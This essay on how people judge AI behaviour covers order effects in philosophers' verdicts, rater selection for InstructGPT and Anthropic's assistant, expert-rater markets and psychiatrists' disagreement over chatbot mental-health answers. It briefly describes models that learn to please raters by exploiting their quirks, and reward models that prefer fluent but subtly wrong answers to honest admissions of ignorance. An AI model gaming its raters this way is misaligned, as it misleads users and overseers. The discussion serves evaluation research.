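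We can test moral judgement without knowing the right answer by checking whether people's verdicts on two cases depend on which they read first. If they do, something other than the cases is influencing them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that these order effects were about as large in professional philosophers as in two comparison groups. They then designed a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), in which any effect of expertise would be more likely to appear.

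In this study, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects read versions of the trolley problem. In the Switch version, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path to save the five, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into its path. Each participant read Switch and one of the other two, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

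Switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first, on the good side of neutral, and 4.2 when it came second, slightly on the bad side. The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push did.

The order of the two actions affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two actions equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger shift among the specialists may be due to chance, but there is no sign that their training protected them.

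Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 of 800 people for certain and a gamble that would save the same number on average, or between similar options in a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of people saved, compared with 79% when they were worded in terms of deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. The researchers also made half of the participants wait before answering and asked them to consider other ways of describing each case. They took nearly twice as long, but the order and wording effects were no smaller.

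This is good evidence that philosophical training does not make quick verdicts on puzzle cases more stable. It is much weaker evidence against the kind of expert Singer describes, who has time to gather information. The participants typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on each trolley case. It is also less clear whether the order of the cases affects philosophers' views on general principles. In the 2012 study, the order changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the 2015 study, it made no significant difference.

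Raters who judge dozens of chatbot conversations in a day are more like the participants than like Singer's expert. The company should at least vary the order in which raters see the conversations, whatever the raters' qualifications.

### When readers prefer a chatbot to an ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The study had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

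The title rightly says "perceived", because the raters could report that advice seemed correct, but the researchers had no answer key to check it against. If McGrath is right, readers will tend to credit advice that matches what they already believe, and a columnist who has thought about a problem for longer may reach a conclusion they don't expect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, saying that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time.

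An earlier comparison gives little support for the idea that expert raters would have been harder to impress. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) showed advice from Appiah and from the older model GPT-4 to people recruited online, business students and a panel of ethics experts. Scientific American reports that they found no significant difference in how useful the advice seemed. So lack of training is probably not the whole reason AI advice does well with the public. But the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and the experts, like the other raters, judged how useful the advice seemed, not whether following it would be right.

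Style may explain part of the result. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones when they didn't know the source. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes that advantage to writing style, and notes that undergraduates wrote the human answers. A pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to try to reduce the difference in style.

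These studies show that people can find an AI system's moral advice at least as convincing as an expert's, but they can't show that the advice is as good. A warm reply that praises the girl's courage and promises to keep her secret might well get higher ratings than a blunt one that says an adult has to know.

### Criteria that experts wrote

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead asked experts to specify what good reasoning about a dilemma should contain. The 53 experts had training or professional experience in moral philosophy, and nearly two-thirds had doctorates. They wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion by importance. Under criteria like these, a response to the girl's case might gain points for noticing that her stepfather could read her phone and lose points for promising total secrecy.

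Two experts then independently checked whether AI answers met the criteria, and their agreement was good (kappa = 0.75). This doesn't show that they would have written the same criteria, because the second expert on each dilemma reviewed and edited the first one's list instead of writing their own.

The benchmark also does not measure whether a conclusion is right. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance. A skilled case for keeping the girl's secret could therefore score as well as a skilled case for breaking it. The criteria did separate arguments that experts had deliberately written at low, medium and high quality. In this respect, judging moral reasoning is much like judging a legal brief, since a reader can recognise a good argument for either side without deciding which side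 should win.

Even criteria for reasoning can favour one expert's way of thinking. Under the benchmark's own rules, a criterion should fit most good answers, not one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used two AI models to check 11,450 of the criteria against this rule and rewrote 44% of them. The average score of 13 AI models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of that rise was inevitable because general criteria are easier to meet. But the rise suggests the models had lost many points for not following a particular expert's line of argument rather than for reasoning badly.

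Zhu and Lazar also had AI models write their own criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. Lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts' lists contained, and those by Mistral 7B, a far smaller and older model, covered 86%. Either most of the experts' points were fairly obvious, or the automated grader overestimated the overlap.

### Harman's relativism

If experts can argue equally well for opposite conclusions, perhaps each conclusion is right for a different group. The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended such a view in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975). He held that morality arises when people implicitly agree to act in certain ways, each intending to do so on the understanding that the others intend the same. On his view, saying that someone morally ought to do something means that the agreement gives them a reason to do it. Harman later compared moral judgements to judgements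 of motion. A passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving.

In one of Harman's examples, an employee of a criminal gang called Murder, Incorporated grew up respecting only fellow members. His next job is to kill a bank manager. Harman thinks we can call this man a criminal and an enemy, and have the police hunt him down. But he thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the man ought not to kill the manager, because that would imply that our moral reasons carry some weight with him.

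Harman's argument rests on more than the fact that people disagree. He also asks why most people think harming others is much worse than failing to help them. We would expect them to think this if morality is a bargain between people of unequal wealth and strength. Everybody gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would give more than they received under a strict duty to help.

Disagreement alone would prove very little. The government scientists and the hill farmers disagreed about penning sheep, and the farmers were right. The three raters might likewise disagree because one of them has the facts wrong or is generalising from unusual clients. It may also be that none of them knows the answer. McGrath argues that controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge. Sherman replies in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that some people can have good grounds for trusting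 their own moral view over others'. Even if McGrath is right, it follows only that the raters don't know what the chatbot should have done, not that there are three correct answers.

Relativism also makes the dispute hard to understand. If the lawyer means "it was right by lawyers' standards" and the child-protection worker means "it was wrong by child-protection workers' standards", they are not contradicting each other, though both would say they were. Harman could answer that they still want the chatbot to do different things, and that each is trying to win the other over, as people do when they bargain. But then the company can't settle the matter by finding out who is right, and has to negotiate or choose a side.

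*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. The program needed one definitive answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and could only approximate the advice of the one who trained it.

Even if Harman is right about morality, his view gives little support to the claim that moral verdicts hold only within a profession. The agreements he describes are between people who have to live together, and the lawyer, the child-protection worker and the parent may all belong to the same society. They probably share its rules against beating children and betraying secrets. Their jobs add further rules but don't exempt them from the shared ones. Harman's relativism is a more serious obstacle to applying one society's verdicts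 in another.

### Duties that come with a role

A simpler explanation of why the raters disagree is that some duties depend on a person's role. A defence lawyer must usually keep secret what a client tells her, though the American Bar Association's model rules let her reveal it to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. A child-protection worker who hears of abuse generally has to act on it. Parents owe their own children a kind of care that neither professional owes those children.

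These standards are local, because each applies only to people in the role, but the verdicts are true for people outside it too. The parent can truly say that the lawyer should keep her client's secret, and the lawyer can truly say that the child-protection worker should report the abuse. Similarly, a French visitor and a local can both truly say that drivers in Britain should keep to the left.

Perhaps each rater was answering the question "what should I do if a girl told me this?" All three answers could then be correct, but none would settle what the chatbot should have done. The chatbot was not the girl's lawyer. Lawyers keep secrets largely so that people in legal trouble can speak freely to someone who is defending them, and nobody had accused the girl of anything. The chatbot was also not a child-protection service, since it had no power to investigate.

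If the company offers the chatbot to teenagers as something to confide in, its role is closer to a school counsellor's. It should then tell users early that it cannot keep every secret, and alert the safety team when a child is in danger. It should probably not contact the girl's home first, because that could warn the stepfather. On these assumptions the child-protection worker was right, and what she said is true for the lawyer and the parent too. If the chatbot were instead a tool that a law firm gave its young clients, the lawyer would have a much stronger case.

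A hired killer has a role too, so anyone who thinks roles create duties has to explain why his doesn't. The natural answer is that a role creates duties only if there are good reasons for it to exist, and those reasons have to persuade people outside the role. Two people who know everything about legal practice can still disagree about whether a lawyer should break confidentiality to protect a child. Specifying the role therefore settles some moral disagreements but not others.

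Experience of the work still matters. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) bases its account of expertise on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it fully into words. The child-protection worker may sense when a child is testing an adult before saying more, and so know better than the others how to break a confidence without losing the girl's trust. That is a reason to consult her about how to do the job well, but it doesn't give her the sole right to decide whether a chatbot should have the job.

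A company could ask its raters to judge the same conversation twice, once as the conduct of a school counsellor and once as that of a lawyer's assistant. This would show how much of their disagreement comes from imagining the AI in different roles. If the lawyer and the child-protection worker agree both times, they first disagreed because they had different roles in mind. If they still disagree when the role and the facts are the same, they probably differ about how much keeping a secret matters.

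## How are the people who rate AI behaviour chosen?

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of how they had picked the raters for their early assistants. OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic ignored agreement and kept people who wrote well. Since then, AI companies have increasingly used professionals recruited by specialist firms, and the public knows much less about who these raters are.

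### OpenAI's screening test

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The screening test had four parts:

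1. Applicants marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings. The researchers compared the marks with their own.
2. Applicants ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
3. Applicants wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. Applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

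The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, though these thresholds were flexible and the final choice was subjective. They included the fourth part because they wanted a team that could recognise offence to many different groups, but could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

Applicants do well on two of the four parts by agreeing with the researchers, and on the third by writing what the researchers like. Only the last part covers knowledge that the researchers might lack, and it relies on what applicants say about themselves.

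The researchers continued to influence raters' judgements after hiring them. They wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. While collecting training data, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations they told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater who followed the instructions both times could therefore prefer one answer in training and a different one in evaluation. The researchers generally told raters to skip tasks that needed expertise they didn't have, so this team was not meant to judge much specialised work.

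### What an agreement screen selects for

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard criteria for screening raters: agreement with other raters and agreement with experts.

A company is building a chatbot that advises tenants in disputes with their landlords. Its designers mark half of several hundred borderline replies as acceptable and half as unacceptable, then ask applicants to judge the same replies. Half of the applicants agree with the designers on 90% of the replies, and the other half on 60%. Each applicant's disagreements with the designers are independent of the other applicants' disagreements.

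A random applicant matches the designers on 75% of replies on average. Two random applicants agree when both match the designers or both depart from them, which happens on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of replies. The company now rejects everyone who scores below 75%, which leaves only the half who match the designers on 90% of replies. Two of these raters agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rises from 0.25 to 0.64.

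The pool of raters looks far more reliable, but whether its verdicts have improved depends on the designers. Suppose there is a fact about which replies would help tenants, and that raters are equally likely to agree with the designers whether the designers are right or wrong.

| Designers are right on | Raters are right on, before the screen | Raters are right on, after the screen |
|---|---|---|
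| 100% of replies | 75% | 90% |
| 50% of replies | 50% | 50% |
| 30% of replies | 40% | 34% |

Agreement rises from 62.5% to 82% in every row, so the company can't use the rise to tell which row applies to it. It would have to compare the replies with something other than its designers' opinions, such as what happened to tenants who followed the advice.

The assumption of independence also makes the screen look better than it is, because a cut-off cannot distinguish a shared dissenting view from carelessness. The applicants who score 60% might all be former housing advisers who reject the same 40% of the designers' verdicts. They would then agree with one another on every reply, compared with 82% agreement among those who passed, but the screen would still remove all of them.

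Raters can agree with each other without passing a screening test. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and Ouyang and colleagues found that these raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. I wouldn't conclude that screening lowers agreement, since the unscreened group produced no training data and may have had easier pairs of responses to judge.

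*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summarising text, suggests that a 75% limit is also rather demanding. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, so an applicant who matched them 75% of the time would have done about as well as a colleague. Their agreement rose to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons, which shows that discussion increases agreement but not that it makes people right. Leaving out the workers who agreed least did not help.

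### The test on raters from outside the team

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the same training method, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who had trained it. A good result would show that the model had learned to please those raters, possibly by exploiting their quirks.

OpenAI could address this with the unscreened group, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the raters whose verdicts had trained it. In a second test, the researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the verdicts of four, and used them to predict the verdicts of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose verdicts the models had learned from. Two screened raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a new rater's verdicts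 almost as well as another screened rater's verdicts would have.

This is evidence that the screened team's judgements hold for other raters, but the two groups were similar. The unscreened raters came from the same suppliers and did the same kind of paid work. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy, as the screened team preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. People can agree that a chatbot should answer the question and still disagree about harder matters, such as whether it should keep an abused girl's secret.

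Neither test involved the people who had written the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater might misread what the user wanted, and that raters couldn't see where an answer would be used. To save money, they had only one person rate most comparisons, so the training data left out much of the disagreement among raters. They also say they are not claiming that their researchers, raters or customers are the right people to consult.

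### Anthropic's bet on good writers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues started with American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept the workers who wrote sophisticated and varied ones. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They told raters that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

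When the researchers later compared their own verdicts with the raters', they found only about 63% agreement, which they described as poor. Anthropic's raters chose their own topics and had few instructions, which gave them more room to differ than OpenAI's raters had, so the selection method may not be the cause.

Despite the low figure, the largest reward model, which the researchers had trained to predict the raters' verdicts, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. The raters' individual quirks may have cancelled out, much as the lawyers' errors did in *JudgmentBench*. The preference training that the model went through before it learned from these raters may also have helped.

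Combining raters' judgements does not remove habits the raters share. The researchers did not expect raters to check many facts, and raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. In one test, the reward model scored a fluent explanation of American presidential elections with subtle errors much higher than a reply admitting that the assistant didn't know how they work. Screening raters for good writing does not prevent this, and screening them for agreement with the researchers wouldn't either if the researchers had the same habit.

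Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of filtering, but only 20 people supplied most of the early data.

### The market for professionals

AI companies whose chatbots draft contracts and read scans have little use for raters who skip tasks beyond their expertise. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes how Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI companies, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Platforms were still offering specialists $100 an hour or more in 2026, according to Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026).

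Reporters have described Mercor's process in the most detail. According to Katherine Bindley's report for The Wall Street Journal, republished by Mint, applicants first have a video interview with an AI system, and a small percentage must share their screens to show their work. Fortune (2026) adds that the interview depends on the applicant's field and that Mercor's staff review it. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes the interview of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. She told the AI interviewer about one of her cases, and it asked for more about the parent, much as her human supervisors used to. Two weeks later she was working on her first tasks.

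An interview like Kozak's tests whether a person can talk like an insider, an ability Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. Their experiments give some reason to think that people with this ability can also judge the work. But practitioners asked the questions and assessed the answers in those experiments, so the results are weak evidence that an AI interviewer can tell real fluency from a good imitation.

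Some jobs require less. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, which advertises work at $50 to $60 an hour, requires either master's-level study or a bachelor's degree from "a prestigious institution" plus two or three years' relevant experience. A prestigious degree is easy to check, but it is a poor substitute for experience of the work. Applicants send a résumé, talk to the AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment.

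Pay influences who applies. The Mint report gives maximum rates of $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a video editor. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* puts the average for all AI trainers at $31, using figures compiled by Mercor. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours of this work as from 40 hours with families. The news reports also describe a motoring journalist who lost his job after more than 20 years and a lawyer who does this work when her own practice is slow. Although these people may be excellent judges, a pool like this probably over-represents professionals who are short of work or poorly paid, so its judgements may not match those of the profession as a whole.

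Companies continue to select raters after hiring them. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. They had to install software that tracked their time, and some saw colleagues disappear from projects after exceeding the target time for a task. One worker, who was writing tasks that a model would fail, had her target cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the tracker and asked chatbots to help. Mercor forbids this and told The Wall Street Journal that it had caught people using AI to critique AI. If raters respond to deadlines in the same way, some of the judgements that companies buy from professionals may sometimes come from chatbots.

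A professional may also end up rating something outside her profession. Dzieza describes a woman he calls Katya, who had worked in journalism and content marketing. After her first project ended abruptly, Mercor offered her another, rating chatbot conversations on matters such as whether the tone was appropriate. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. A language teacher in Hanoi would have known more about those conversations than Katya did.

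Outsiders can seldom find out how common such mismatches are. Workers know the AI company only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them to name it if they find out who it is. Mercor's clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, but that doesn't show the professions or countries of the people whose judgements were used for a particular model. OpenAI has published more about the expert panels for HealthBench and GDPval, its tests of medical answers and professional tasks. The amount of undisclosed work is large. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

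### Three roles for a rater

Whether any of these methods is good depends on what the company wants from its raters. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

Raters in the *extension* role apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. If a rater for the tenants' chatbot departs from those views, the designers can overrule her.

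Raters who serve as *evidence* tell the designers something they don't already know, either about the world, such as whether an eviction notice is valid, or about a community, such as whether tenants would find a reply insulting. The designers may still disagree with these raters, but it would be irrational to ignore them.

Raters who act as an *authority* decide what the system should do. Because of who they are, the company has a reason to act on their verdict even if it thinks they are mistaken. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

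| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the verdicts | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers | A majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree | A majority is usually enough |
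| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't demand agreement, since views may really differ | Keep the percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Don't demand agreement with anyone | Use a fair rule, perhaps a majority vote |

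Coyne's check for factual evidence is too lenient when raters share the same training, because they may also share the same mistakes. Otherwise, his scheme is useful for finding faults in actual practice. He places InstructGPT mainly under extension, and its researchers did write that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But they also wanted raters who could recognise offence in cultures the researchers didn't know. An applicant from Dhaka who flagged an insult that no researcher recognised would have lost marks in the screening, even though its fourth question was meant to find people with that knowledge.

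He classes Anthropic's project as evidence because it let raters use their own judgement, but he objects that the researchers weakened that judgement by discussing hard cases with raters on Slack, a messaging service. That criticism seems misplaced, since Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to make sure the pay was fair and to hear about problems. OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, used a chat room to answer questions about difficult cases.

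Vague instructions can leave raters unsure of their role. If a company asks only whether a reply is harmless, one rater may apply company policy, another her own view and a third her guess about public opinion. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters agree so little. That is plausible, and a company could test it by giving the same replies to three groups, each with a different version of the question.

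A group of raters could both supply evidence and hold authority, as a jury does. A jury's verdict carries weight because juries tend to get the facts right and because the court chose the jurors at random. But a company can't give raters authority and also drop those who disagree with it.

Companies hire lawyers and doctors to rate AI behaviour because of what they know, so their ratings should provide evidence based on that knowledge. If a company then checks the lawyers against its own answers and drops those who disagree, it is paying lawyers' rates to have its own judgement applied to more cases. It can still tell the public that lawyers approved the system, which makes the lawyers look responsible for choices that the company controlled.

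Coyne proposes collecting verdicts separately for different kinds of question. He would treat the right dose of a drug as a matter for evidence and let the company largely decide the system's tone, since the system is its product. He would give a representative group authority over whether the system takes sides in political controversies. This would be more informative than asking which reply is better, but someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone. Coyne accepts that this decision raises the same question about roles.

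### Do insiders have the right to decide?

The standing claim is that only people who do the work have the right to decide how an AI system should do it. Coyne, who does not require raters to have done the work, suggests that they can acquire authority if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to be bound by them.

A lawyer who rates briefs through a platform was not chosen to represent other lawyers, let alone their clients, and the company can discard her verdicts or end her contract. Her experience is a good reason to believe her and gives her access to the rating process, but it does not give her standing in it.

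The nurses who want the final say over their handover notes have a better case. Suppose the hospital draws ten of the ward's forty nurses by lot, asks them how the AI system should write the notes, and promises to do what they decide. Those ten then represent the ward's nurses. But patients and doctors depend on the notes too. If the nurses vote for shorter notes that leave out what patients say about their pain, the patients will suffer for it without having had a vote. The nurses therefore have a strong claim to decide the order and layout of the notes, but a much weaker claim to decide what the notes may omit.

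Professions sometimes have authority over people outside them. In many countries the law lets a medical board decide who may practise and what counts as misconduct. This fits the wider list of grounds for authority that Coyne mentions, which includes consent, fairness and good results as well as representation. But a single doctor who rates AI behaviour on a platform doesn't have this authority, because the law gives it to the board, which has procedures and is accountable to others.

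Random selection also has weaknesses. A tenant who dislikes the chatbot's rules may reasonably ask why a few hundred strangers should settle them for her, particularly if the company chose the population, wrote the question and could withdraw its promise. Jury learning, one of Coyne's examples of authority, predicts how different raters would judge a comment and lets the developer choose which groups sit on the simulated jury, and in what proportions. When those groups disagree, the developer can decide the verdict by choosing the jury. Raters would have more real authority if someone outside the company drew the sample and the company had to publish its reasons whenever it overruled the raters.

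## How far do experts in one profession agree, and why?

A company that hires members of a profession to rate AI behaviour can use their verdicts most easily when they agree. If two of them disagree about an answer, the company has to choose between their verdicts before it can ask whether either holds for people outside the profession.

Researchers have measured agreement within a profession for psychiatrists, therapists, physicians and graders from 44 occupations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores range from about 0.15 to almost 0.8. The lowest and highest scores both come from mental health, so the raters' field can't explain the difference.

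### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts like those a person with mental health problems might type into a chatbot. Some were blunt and others oblique. In one prompt about alcohol, the user admits to drinking far more than before, while in another version the user mentions only that the after-work routine has become more elaborate and that mornings are hard. Four AI models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered 90 prompts each.

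Three psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. They agreed very little, even though they had first spent 90 minutes in calibration, practising on examples together and discussing their differences. The table gives each psychiatrist's average score and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers. Researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor.

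| Quality | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
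| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The lowest figure is for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and advised the user to see a professional when necessary. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and found three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt somebody, and generally passed answers that avoided it. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and not try again. C considered culture and circumstances, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another. They also judged boundaries differently. C gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied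 if the answer didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, and that more calibration would mostly teach them to conform. This is convincing for boundaries, because C stated a rule that fits the scores closely, but less convincing for the other qualities. Each outlook belonged to only one psychiatrist, so the study cannot separate the effect of an outlook from other differences between the psychiatrists. The researchers also searched the interviews for explanations of score patterns they had already found.

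Some of the split over boundaries may also come from the wording of the scale. A 2 meant the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 meant it stated the chatbot's role clearly and recommended professional care when warranted. No score fits an answer that recommends professional care and doesn't overstep, but also doesn't mention being an AI. C would give it a lower score because the reminder is missing, while A would give it a higher one for the referral. If the form had asked about the reminder and the referral separately, the two psychiatrists might well have agreed on both, though they would still have disagreed about how much a missing reminder matters.

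Averaging their scores does not solve this. A 2 and a 4 average to a 3, which on this scale describes a slightly too directive answer with a partial disclaimer, and neither psychiatrist had described the answer that way.

### How bad was the disagreement?

Part of the problem may be that the answers were too alike, which lowers an ICC however careful the raters are. If the raters' errors have a variance of 0.4 and the real variance between answers is 1.2, the ICC is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75. If the real variance is only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

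The psychiatrists' average scores for harm were between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, and this bunching near the top of the scale probably lowered the ICC for those two qualities. The gaps between scores were often modest, with a psychiatrist's score about half a point, on average, from the mean of the three. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 3 are an average of 0.44 points from their mean, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 are 0.67 points from theirs. Bunching is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the low ICCs, because the ICC for active listening was only 0.30 even though its scores had more room to vary in both directions.

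Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. The researchers take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But a constant gap between raters can also produce a negative alpha. If two psychiatrists gave every answer a 4 and the third gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though none of them ranked any answer above another. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, so the psychiatrists' rankings of the answers agreed a little, and they disagreed mainly about how strictly to score.

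A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can tolerate that kind of disagreement, since a rater who is equally strict with both won't favour either. It is a serious problem for a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because C would fail nearly every answer on boundaries and A would pass most of them.

The study also probably misdescribes Rater C. Jafari and colleagues treat high scores on the two harm scales as more harm, so they describe C as the rater who found the answers most harmful and least adequate. But in the rubric the psychiatrists were given, a 5 for severity meant no foreseeable harm and a 1 meant that death or irreversible harm was likely. If C followed the rubric, C thought the answers *less* harmful than the other two did, but rated them lowest of the three for empathy and disclaimers. The rubric's direction is also more plausible,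 because otherwise all three psychiatrists thought the average answer was close to the most dangerous possible.

Scores lay an average of 0.60 points from the three raters' mean for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit disorder, a statistically significant but small difference. The researchers stress that disagreement was greatest where the stakes were highest, but answers to people with hallucinations produced marginally more disagreement than those about suicide. Disagreement also varied by model. On boundaries, it was highest for GPT-5's answers, at an average of 0.92 points, while on empathy the psychiatrists disagreed most about Grok-4's. A reliability figure from one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another's.

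Three raters is a very small sample. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were 360 answers, but they don't show how closely three other psychiatrists would have agreed. On boundaries, most of the gap comes from C, since the averages of A and B were less than 0.3 points apart. But even A and B gave the same score only 38% of the time across all eight qualities, and when they differed, A usually gave the higher score.

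Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (2026) also reports that more than 100 psychiatrists polled at a conference split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This makes it less likely that the three raters were unusual. But the poll was informal, and the audience was seeing a few examples for the first time, much unlike a calibrated panel. Psychiatrists often disagree about real patients too. Jafari and colleagues note that in field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

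### Six clinicians with a checklist

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They tested VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. AI models played ten fictional users, some at immediate risk and others at none, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Each conversation ran for up to 20 turns.

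The six raters were two psychologists, two counsellors and two family therapists, with between 8 and 21 years of clinical experience. All six worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed the benchmark. Each conversation had three raters, who worked independently and used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts or given details of a crisis service. Their answers produced a grade on each of five dimensions. The grade was best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant, and the most serious fault determined it.

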